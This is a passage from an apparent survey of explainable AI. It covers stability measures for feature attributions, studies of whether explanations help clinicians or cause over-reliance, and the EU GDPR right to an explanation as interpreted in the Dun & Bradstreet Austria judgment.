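Write E(x) for the explanation of an input x, as a list of scores, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined maximum sensitivity as the furthest the explanation moves for any input x′ within a distance r of x:

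maximum sensitivity = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had divided by how far the input moved, which gives the local Lipschitz ratio:

local Lipschitz ratio = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over the same x′

In both cases, a lower value means a more stable explanation. Software can test only a sample of nearby inputs, so it may miss the one that changes the explanation most. Some testers report the average change instead of the maximum, but *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) argues that in high-stakes settings a single large deviation matters even when the average looks acceptable. Neither formula includes the model's output, so the tester has to check separately that the output stayed nearly the same.

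When the method runs again or the developer retrains the model, the input doesn't move, and testers compare the explanations directly. A common measure is the Jaccard overlap between two sets of top features, A and B:

J = (number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in A or B)

If two lists of five features share three, J is 3/7, or 0.43. Krishna and colleagues' feature agreement is 3/5 for the same lists, so the two figures are not interchangeable. To compare many runs at once, *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement between the rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). W ignores the sizes of the scores, so the paper adds a second measure for those.

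There is no ground truth for checking these measures either. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) reports that Hedström and colleagues compared the approach of Yeh and colleagues with that of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola and got no clear result.

### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Take an invented model that scores the opacity in each lung, x₁ for the left and x₂ for the right, and outputs the higher score:

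f = max(x₁, x₂)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient | Shapley values, compared with two clear lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The output is the same for both films, but the gradient attributes it entirely to the left lung on one and to the right lung on the other. The inputs differ by 0.014 and the gradients by 1.41, 100 times as much. Starting from (1.00, 0.99), the maximum sensitivity is 0 for a radius of 0.005 and 1.41 for a radius of 0.01, so whether the explanation counts as stable can depend on the radius. The local Lipschitz ratio comes close to 200, because the nearest input with the opposite gradient is only 0.007 away. If the two scores were closer, this ratio would grow without limit, while the maximum sensitivity for the larger radius would stay at 1.41.

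Ghorbani and colleagues argue that in such cases the method works correctly and the network is fragile. The gradient is meant to show how a tiny change in each feature would affect the output, and it does so accurately at both points. But this model's output is steady, and the Shapley values moved only as far as the input did. The lung in which a small further increase would raise the score changes abruptly, and only explanations that report this have to change abruptly too.

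Whether the jump is a fault therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that a developer debugging a model may want an exact trace from output to input, including anything erratic in it. Someone who wants to understand the disease as well as the model needs an explanation that focuses on features the model uses consistently for similar inputs. A radiologist who sees only the left lung highlighted would probably conclude that the score depends on it, but the score would still be 0.99 without the left opacity.

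Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A program that prints the same heat map over the lungs for every film has a maximum sensitivity of zero, but its maps are worthless. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure both stability and infidelity, which checks the sizes of the attributions. In their experiment on ImageNet photographs, the explanation designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest maximum sensitivity, 1.33, so a developer choosing by stability alone would have ranked it last.

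### Small changes in photographs

Deep networks contain many copies of this small model. Units that compute max(0, x) output zero when their input is negative, and each has a sharp bend where the gradient jumps. An image with tens of thousands of pixels is likely to lie close to some of these bends.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested how small random changes to an image affect its explanation, using 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, and compared the 1,000 pixels with the highest importance scores before and after. The predicted class never changed and the network's confidence barely moved, but on average fewer than 30% of those pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the image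 with that on a reference image. An overlap of 30% corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.18.

The figure makes the maps seem less stable than they would look to a viewer. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps, only small patches within them. A radiologist looking for the highlighted lobe might notice no change, while software that lists the top pixels would produce a very different list. They also tested explanations by example, which rank training images by how much they influenced an output. After random noise of a similar size, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.8 with the originals, so these explanations were fairly stable.

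In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested the worst case for six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, using 100 photographs for each. For every method, they could alter photographs almost invisibly so that their explanation maps resembled those of unrelated pictures. The predicted class stayed the same, and the model's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. Explanations can therefore also be made misleading on purpose.

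Their theory explains why this is possible. All the inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface curves sharply, the perpendicular swings round within a short distance:

change in the gradient's direction ≤ greatest curvature × distance along the surface

The theorem assumes that the network's activation functions have been smoothed. In an ordinary network, these functions have sharp bends, so the curvature has no limit, as in the case of the two lungs.

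Both experiments used everyday photographs and networks that are now old. Films also differ between hospitals far more than this noise alters them, and the output may then change too.

### Repeated runs

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM always give the same map for the same network and image. LIME doesn't, because it fits its formula to randomly altered copies of the input. *S-LIME* (2021) trained a model on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on its prediction for one randomly chosen case, listing the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. A doctor who ran the software once could not have told these three from the others.

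*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls LIME stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes two indices based on this idea. One measures whether the runs select the same variables, and the other measures whether they give a variable the same coefficient. If every run selects "unpaid bills" but its coefficient varies between −0.2 and −2, the refused loan applicant knows what counted against her but not whether paying one bill would make much difference.

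Random sampling also complicates the evidence about small input changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to images of handwritten digits and found that LIME's explanations changed dramatically while the predicted probability barely changed. They concluded that methods that alter the input and query the model are less stable than those based on gradients. But LIME's explanation would have varied somewhat even if it had been run again on the unaltered digit. If instability is measured as the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, this random variation can produce a very large ratio when the input change is tiny. A tester can separate the two effects by repeating LIME on the original image and measuring how much the explanations still vary.

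### Retrained models of equal accuracy

Suppose that nearly everyone in a bank's data has been at their address for as many years as in their job. The bank trains its model three times and gets three formulas that differ only in these terms:

| | Weight on years at address | Weight on years in job | Contribution for three years of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 + 0 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 1.5 |
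| Third model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 + 0.75 |

All three models give this applicant the same score, and they would do equally well on any accuracy test that uses similar people. If the bank refuses her in March using the first model and again in April using the second, the reason in her letter changes from her short time at her address to her short time in her job. Both letters are faithful, since each describes the model used for that decision.

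Averaging the attributions over all three models gives 0.75 for each feature. This is a sensible summary of what the data support, and a developer might use it to decide which features to study further. But it would be a false explanation of the March refusal, because the first model does not use her job.

Kibria and colleagues describe a measure that Janssens and colleagues used for a system that detects rumours. Janssens and colleagues split the data into K parts, trained K models that each left out a different part, and averaged the Jaccard overlap of the top N features over all pairs of models:

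stability = (sum of J over all pairs) / (K × (K − 1) / 2)

Five models make ten pairs. A low result doesn't show whether the models rely on different features or the explanation method is erratic. Removing the top features and checking each model's output would help distinguish these cases.

Two equally accurate models can also make different decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, they can disagree about as many as 20% of patients, and their explanations ought to differ where they disagree. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compares classifiers that measure the distance between people's data in different ways. It warns that explanations obtained with one measure may not be interchangeable with those from another, even when performance is similar. When the data had fewer dimensions, the measures could describe the group more similarly while the classifiers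 agreed less about individuals. Anyone comparing explanations across retrained models should therefore first select the cases where the outputs match.

### Explanations of several modalities

Researchers have rarely tested the stability of multi-modal explanations. For research up to early 2024, Kibria and colleagues list 18 studies that measured faithfulness in some form and 47 that relied on qualitative judgement, but only one, the rumour study, that measured stability. They add that a proper test would have to change every combination of modalities.

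Later work provides some figures. Qin and colleagues ran LEMON, DIME and MM-SHAP repeatedly on the same questions about photographs and correlated the feature rankings from different runs, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Model explained | DIME | MM-SHAP | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LXMERT | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

So although LEMON takes little computation, its rankings shift noticeably from run to run. DIME is much more stable on CLIP but the least stable of the three on LXMERT, even though it queried LXMERT more often, so the number of queries can't be the only cause of instability. Combining modalities isn't the only cause either, because when Qin and colleagues used ordinary SHAP to score only the image regions, the correlation was 0.62 for CLIP and 0.16 for LXMERT. They attribute LEMON's variation to the random alterations and to correlated features,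 since a formula that keeps only a few features must choose somewhat arbitrarily among correlated ones.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Two models used only text, one used text and layout, and one used text, layout and the page image. Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across a network's layers, ranked first for stability under small input changes but was not among the top four for faithfulness. It was also one of the two worst methods at concentrating its scores on a few features. A map that spreads its scores over the whole page has little room to change, so it partly resembles a constant explanation, which is the same for every input. Occlusion, which covers one part of the document at a time, ranked first for faithfulness and fourth for stability.

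These are average ranks, and many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The infidelity measure hardly distinguished the methods, so Saifullah and colleagues judged it unsuitable for these tests and relied on other measures of faithfulness. Judging stability together with faithfulness is useful only if the faithfulness test works for the model in question.

Written explanations need different measures, because two texts can share most of their words and still contradict each other. "There is an opacity in the left lung" and "there is no opacity in the left lung" have a word overlap (Jaccard) of 0.78. "The left lung looks cloudy" means much the same as the first sentence, but their overlap is only 0.30. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues (2020) instead searched automatically for inputs that lead a model to contradict itself, for example by saying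 in one explanation that an image shows a dog and in another that the same image doesn't. A model that explained its answers about pairs of sentences produced a significant number of such contradictions. A contradiction indicates a fault in either how the model decides or how it writes its explanations, but doesn't show which. A model that wrote "opacity in the left lung" for every X-ray would never contradict itself, so this method too must be combined with a test of faithfulness.

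Rewording the input should leave the explanation's meaning unchanged. If a note changes from "short of breath" to "breathless", a stable attribution gives the new word the same total score as the old phrase. Bhowal, Mahanta et al. found that rewording the written reasoning of medical models rarely changed their answers, but a model that keeps its answer may still give different reasons for it.

The loss of a modality is harder to judge, because the explanation sometimes has to change. Suppose x₁ in the earlier formula is the evidence from the film, with a value of 1.00, and x₂ is the evidence from the note, with a value of 0.99. If the film is missing and the software sets x₁ to zero, the output only falls to 0.99, but the gradient switches completely from the film to the note. This switch is correct, because a missing film cannot contribute to the diagnosis. An explanation that stayed the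 same would still credit the film, the fault that Kamalov called phantom attribution in the dementia study.

### What averaging and smoothing cost

The simplest way to reduce variation between runs is to use more samples or average several runs. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. For LEMON on CLIP, that would mean about 11,000 runs of the model and 30 seconds per explanation. *BayLIME* notes that running the model takes up most of LIME's computing time. Developers who want a faster tool therefore cut the number of queries, which makes the explanations less consistent. The number of samples needed is also hard to know in advance, so *S-LIME* uses a statistical test to decide when to stop sampling.

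With more samples, LIME converges on one answer for a given neighbourhood size, but a different size can still give a different answer, as it did for the patient with a cough and a fever. A wide neighbourhood usually steadies the coefficients because more of the altered copies count, though a straight-line formula may then fit the model poorly. *OptiLIME* looks for the highest stability at which the formula still fits well enough. Qin and colleagues suggest reporting the median of several runs. A radiologist would benefit from seeing the spread as well, since a median of 50% for the film could come from runs that all gave about 50% or ones that ranged from 20% to 80%.

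Smoothing, as in SmoothGrad, addresses small input changes. For the model of two lungs, SmoothGrad's score for the left lung is simply the share of noisy copies of the input in which the left lung has the higher value:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Explanation at (1.00, 0.99) | Explanation at (0.99, 1.00) | Movement of the explanation divided by movement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
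| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 52 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 6 |

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general limit on how fast SmoothGrad's explanations can change. The limit is tighter when the noise is larger and looser when the model's gradients are larger.

Too much noise makes the explanation useless. With a standard deviation of 10, an input of (1.00, 0.20) gets an explanation of about (0.52, 0.48), although the right lung's score would have to rise by 0.8 before it affected the output. Even with moderate smoothing, the explanation describes the model's average behaviour around the film rather than its behaviour at the film itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that the tension is between being faithful at one point and being faithful on average over its neighbourhood,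 and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed.

The results of Yeh and colleagues support this for mild smoothing. They multiplied each map by the input and tested it on ImageNet with and without SmoothGrad, where lower is better for both measures:

| Method | Maximum sensitivity | With smoothing | Infidelity | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
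| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Smoothing cut sensitivity by roughly half or more, and infidelity stayed about the same. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the gradient's sensitivity stayed at 1.15 after smoothing. The most stable maps in the table come from smoothed guided backpropagation, and guided backpropagation is the method whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Good scores on stability and on a single measure of faithfulness are therefore not enough reason to trust a method.

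SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies, so it takes 10 to 50 times as much computing. Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect in a single pass by rounding off the sharp bends in the network's units when computing the map. The original network still makes the prediction, so strictly speaking, the map explains a slightly different network.

More stable maps may not help the people who read them. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to rely only on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely only on the caption beside it. They then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which half of the image each model used. Participants were right 47% of the time with plain gradient maps and 50% with smoothed ones, a difference of one correct answer in 32 judgements per method. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 88% of the time with the explanation designed to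 minimise infidelity, which scored how much each half of the image mattered.

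## What do clinicians need from explanations, and do explanations help them?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful and stable without involving doctors. But they have to ask doctors what they want from explanations, and run experiments to learn whether doctors diagnose better with explanations.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive care doctors to imagine an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. They asked the emergency doctors to imagine a patient who seemed well but whom software had ranked as high risk.

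The clinicians wanted to know which facts about this patient had produced the result, so that they could compare them with their own judgement and justify their next step to colleagues and patients. They also wanted to know how certain the result was. Hospital software already interrupts them with too many alarms, so they suggested that a model could report only results with very high certainty. They wanted to know where the model falls short, for instance because it had no access to part of the patient's history. They did not expect a perfect model, and could accept a less accurate one if they understood why it underperformed. They liked the idea of seeing examples of similar patients to help with diagnosis, but not in an emergency.

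These ten people all worked at one hospital, already knew about machine-learning tools, and had not yet used the software they were discussing. But the radiologists in Thailand who use such software every day also valued confidence scores. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, gives nearly the same list: the evidence for the output, its uncertainty, the relevant limitations, and what the result means for the decision at hand.

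The Toronto clinicians' wish to see features that agree with evidence-based practice is risky, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model, such as the one that relies on a hospital marker, has to conflict with that practice. Comparing an explanation with the patient helps only if the clinician treats such a mismatch as a reason to doubt the model's output.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

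Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models. They counted how many studies with a dedicated measurement of each outcome found a positive effect:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Mixed, none or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
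| Clinicians find the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Clinicians trust the system more | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Clinicians make better decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Clinicians are less likely to accept wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Most of the evidence on usefulness, understanding and trust comes from clinicians' own ratings, which can be too generous. In one of the studies, 27 ophthalmologists often understood the output less well than they thought. More trust is also a doubtful benefit if clinicians trust wrong outputs more too, and only six studies properly tested whether they do.

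The 23 positive results for decisions are less impressive than they look. Ud Din and colleagues include an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps explaining it. The 0.8-point gain from the maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that neurosurgeons made after seeing them were wrong.

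*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review from February 2026, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Ud Din and colleagues found the imaging studies too different to combine, so no pooled estimate of the effect is available for imaging. About two thirds of their studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and they rated only eight at low risk of bias.

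### How to tell useful reliance from over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. An explanation can increase over-reliance and still improve average accuracy. Suppose a doctor decides whether films show pneumonia, with these invented results:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows a correct output | 80% | 90% |
| Doctor rejects a wrong output | 60% | 40% |
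| Doctor's accuracy if 90% of outputs are correct | 78% | 85% |
| Doctor's accuracy if 50% of outputs are correct | 70% | 65% |

If a is the share of correct outputs, the doctor's accuracy is

accuracy = a × (share of correct outputs followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

The explanation makes the doctor agree with the software more often, whether the software is right or wrong. The same explanation would therefore produce a seven-point gain in a study where 90% of the outputs were correct, but a five-point loss at a hospital where half were wrong. Such a high error rate is plausible, since about half or more of the flags that Chapagai and colleagues examined were wrong.

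*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect of this kind from written explanations in an experiment with multi-modal advice. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, but this difference was not significant. Overall, explanations improved appropriate reliance by two to four points, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

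A study therefore has to include wrong outputs, report results for correct and wrong outputs separately, and compare the explanation with the same prediction alone. It is also useful to know what each doctor would have decided without help. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI answer with citations. They then calculated two rates, following a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

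- Of the cases where the physician was first wrong and the AI was right, how often did the physician switch to the AI's answer?
- Of the cases where the physician was first right and the AI was wrong, how often did the physician keep the original answer?

Both rates should be as high as possible. They were 64.3% and 64.6%, but they differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the AI's answer:

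| | Citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a correct AI answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but nobody saw the AI's answers without citations, so the citations' contribution is unknown. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the citations supported the answers, and some may have found a citation convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. The wrong answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model, and the two figures for wrong answers rest on only 48 decisions. Still, the citations were informative, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. A physician who uses such a signal will be right more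 often overall, but wrong in most cases where a citation appears to support a wrong answer.

Answering before seeing AI advice may make people reluctant to change their minds. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Each physician chose treatments in four to six written cases and received AI advice on all but one, which the researchers picked at random. In the cases without advice, which served as a baseline, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time.

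### Heat maps that showed the bias

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written case descriptions to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. The AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

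Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to report pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. For those patients, the heat map highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%, and it changed by these amounts in percentage points. The last figure comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026):

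| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Results were slightly better with the maps in both rows. But clinicians who saw a biased prediction with a map still did 9.1 points worse than without AI, and the researchers concluded that the maps had not helped them recover.

This result is troubling because the maps pointed to the feature that the biased model was using, as their defenders hope they will, and most of the harm remained. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A hospital physician may not recognise a highlighted bone as a sign that the model is estimating age. Radiologists might do better, but this experiment didn't include them as a group. It also used written cases in an online survey from 2022 and early 2023,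 so we don't know whether clinicians would have noticed the pattern after months of using the same model.

### Text, heat maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays with a suggested finding and judged whether the finding was present. The X-rays were split into four sets of 20. One set had no explanation, one had a Grad-CAM heat map, one had a written reason, and one had both. The researchers randomised the order of the sets and chose the cases so that 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

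Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Correctness is separate from faithfulness, since a sentence may correctly describe a pale patch that the network did not use, or a patch that is not the disease the software suggests.

Over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated correct suggestions from wrong ones:

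- When the suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.
- When the suggestion was wrong but the text contained mostly correct information, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.
- When the suggestion was correct but the explanation was poor, text alone gave the best results, 6.6 points above maps and 5.7 above both together.

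Text therefore made people agree more, which helped when the software was right and did harm when it was wrong. This effect is likely given how the system wrote its text. The network first chose a finding, and a language component then wrote a reason for it in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on, so even a wrong finding came with a reason in a radiologist's confident tone. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* mentions this general problem as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create unwarranted trust.

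Participants preferred the text explanations, even though these had misled them. In a survey after the experiment, text had the best average rank and heat maps had the worst, below even no explanation. Participants also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the accuracy was the same by design.

The combination of text and map did best when the explanation was good and the suggestion correct, or the explanation poor and the suggestion wrong. In those cases, participants given both were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the suggestion, their accuracy fell by 3.9 points, a result just short of statistical significance. A doctor cannot tell which kind of case they are looking at. Whether the combination would help in a hospital depends on how often a system writes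 good explanations for bad suggestions, but the researchers selected their cases to cover all levels of quality evenly.

The model used a DenseNet image network and a small language component, so its text was probably less fluent than that of current systems. Better text could describe the film more accurately, but Kayser and colleagues' results suggest it would also make wrong suggestions harder to reject. The participants worked online with no patient at stake. They took 36 seconds per film without an explanation and 43 seconds with both types of explanation.

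Heat maps caused less over-reliance than text, but there is little evidence that they reduce over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The heat maps and details were made by hand, so a poor attribution method can't be the reason.

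### A second look at 160 films

Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, tested heat maps for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be life-threatening. One experienced radiologist and two trainees read 160 films, of which 110 showed a pneumothorax. They diagnosed each film twice, first with the model's prediction and then with a map as well. The maps came from Grad-CAM for 70 films and from a method based on a vision transformer's attention for another 70. The other 20 films had artificial maps, half random and half drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax.

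With the maps, the readers found 216 of 330 cases instead of 211, raising their sensitivity from 64% to 65%. They correctly cleared 126 of 150 healthy films both with and without the maps. Grad-CAM maps did not improve either figure. The attention maps accounted for three of the five extra cases.

Five extra cases among three readers are too few to show an effect, and Wollek and colleagues did not claim statistical significance. Some readers may also have noticed more just because they looked at the film again. The random maps were a good way to check this, but ten maps were too few.

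The readers' success also closely followed the model's. Before seeing the maps, they found 77% of the cases the model had detected but only 41% of those it had missed. After seeing the maps, they found 79% and 43%. Part of this gap must come from films that are hard for both people and software, but the readers did not read the films without AI, so nobody can tell how much came from over-reliance.

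The readers found 47% of the attention maps and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps useful. They also said the maps helped them understand the model's weaknesses, such as treating a chest tube as evidence of a pneumothorax. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a model that relies on them may miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Knowing this about a model could help a radiologist for years, even if it changed few diagnoses in a test of 160 films.

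### Where explanations helped

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the better evidence for explanations, because it compared them with the prediction alone. Its system names the features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marks where they appear. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles, first with only the AI's prediction and then with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

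The gain was less than half an image per dermatologist on average; 34 improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. All of them saw the explanations in the second round, on images they had already diagnosed, so practice may account for some of the gain. Showing half of them the explanations in the first round would have addressed this.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, but the participants saw only correct advice. Any explanation that made people agree with the advice more often would therefore have improved their accuracy, a limitation that the paper acknowledges.

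Some designs make it harder for clinicians to agree with the AI without thinking. Ud Din and colleagues found six studies of safety, and the two with positive results both used such designs. One showed 16 doctors similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think that such explanations work because the reader has to compare alternatives. This is plausible, and it fits Miller's finding that people want contrasts in everyday explanations, but the two studies included only 26 clinicians in total, too few to settle the question.

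The effect of explanations also depends on the user's experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis with several kinds of explanation, including text from language models. Lay people became more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Results from students or volunteers may therefore overstate the risk that specialists will rely too much on AI, and results from specialists may understate that risk for everyone else.

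Almost all of these experiments used stored images or written cases. Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses despite the model's high accuracy. Another reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time or measured whether patients fared better.

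Researchers have also concentrated on only part of what the clinicians in Toronto asked for. Of the 51 studies, 37 tested attributions such as heat maps, and only two tested explanations based on uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing a prediction alone with a prediction plus explanation, and with a prediction plus explanation and uncertainty. Such a trial should have a fourth group that sees the prediction and its uncertainty but no explanation, to test whether an explanation adds anything to the model's confidence score. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests without readers, that score already separated correct flags from wrong ones better than heat maps did. Confidence scores may not help clinicians either. In one of the reviewed studies, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the software added confidence scores and then tumour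 maps to its plain output.

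## What do laws and regulators require?

Hospitals can mostly decide for themselves whether to show their doctors a heat map. A company that uses an automated system to refuse a customer has less freedom, because EU law gives the customer a right to an explanation. The required content of this explanation overlaps only partly with the qualities that researchers test.

### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

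The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions mainly in Articles 15 and 22. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people find out what an organisation does with their data. For automated decisions, this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved".

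Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, part of its introductory text. The Court of Justice settled the question in the Austrian customer's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

The customer, whom the judgment calls CK, first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing anything further. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce that ruling, but the city refused because it thought the company had already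 met its obligation. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what "meaningful information" must include.

The information CK did receive also seemed to be wrong. It showed that she had very good credit standing, while the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what the company should give her: the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

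The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court based this on the purpose of the right, because people cannot effectively contest a decision under Article 22 if they do not understand the reasons for it.

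The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The explanation "equal weighting" was short and easy to read, but if the company calculated the real score differently, it has to explain how. However, the Court did not give CK the means to check the explanation herself. It treated checking the accuracy of her personal data as a separate part of Article 15 and did not adopt the expert's list.

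The right covers only automated decisions, but a credit score can count as one even if the agency that calculates it leaves the final decision to its client. The Court had already ruled this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, the score counts if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

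### Which explanations would pass?

The judgment suggests a counterfactual explanation. For a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. But the Court of Justice of the European Union also required that she be able to understand which of her data the company used, and added in its press release that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

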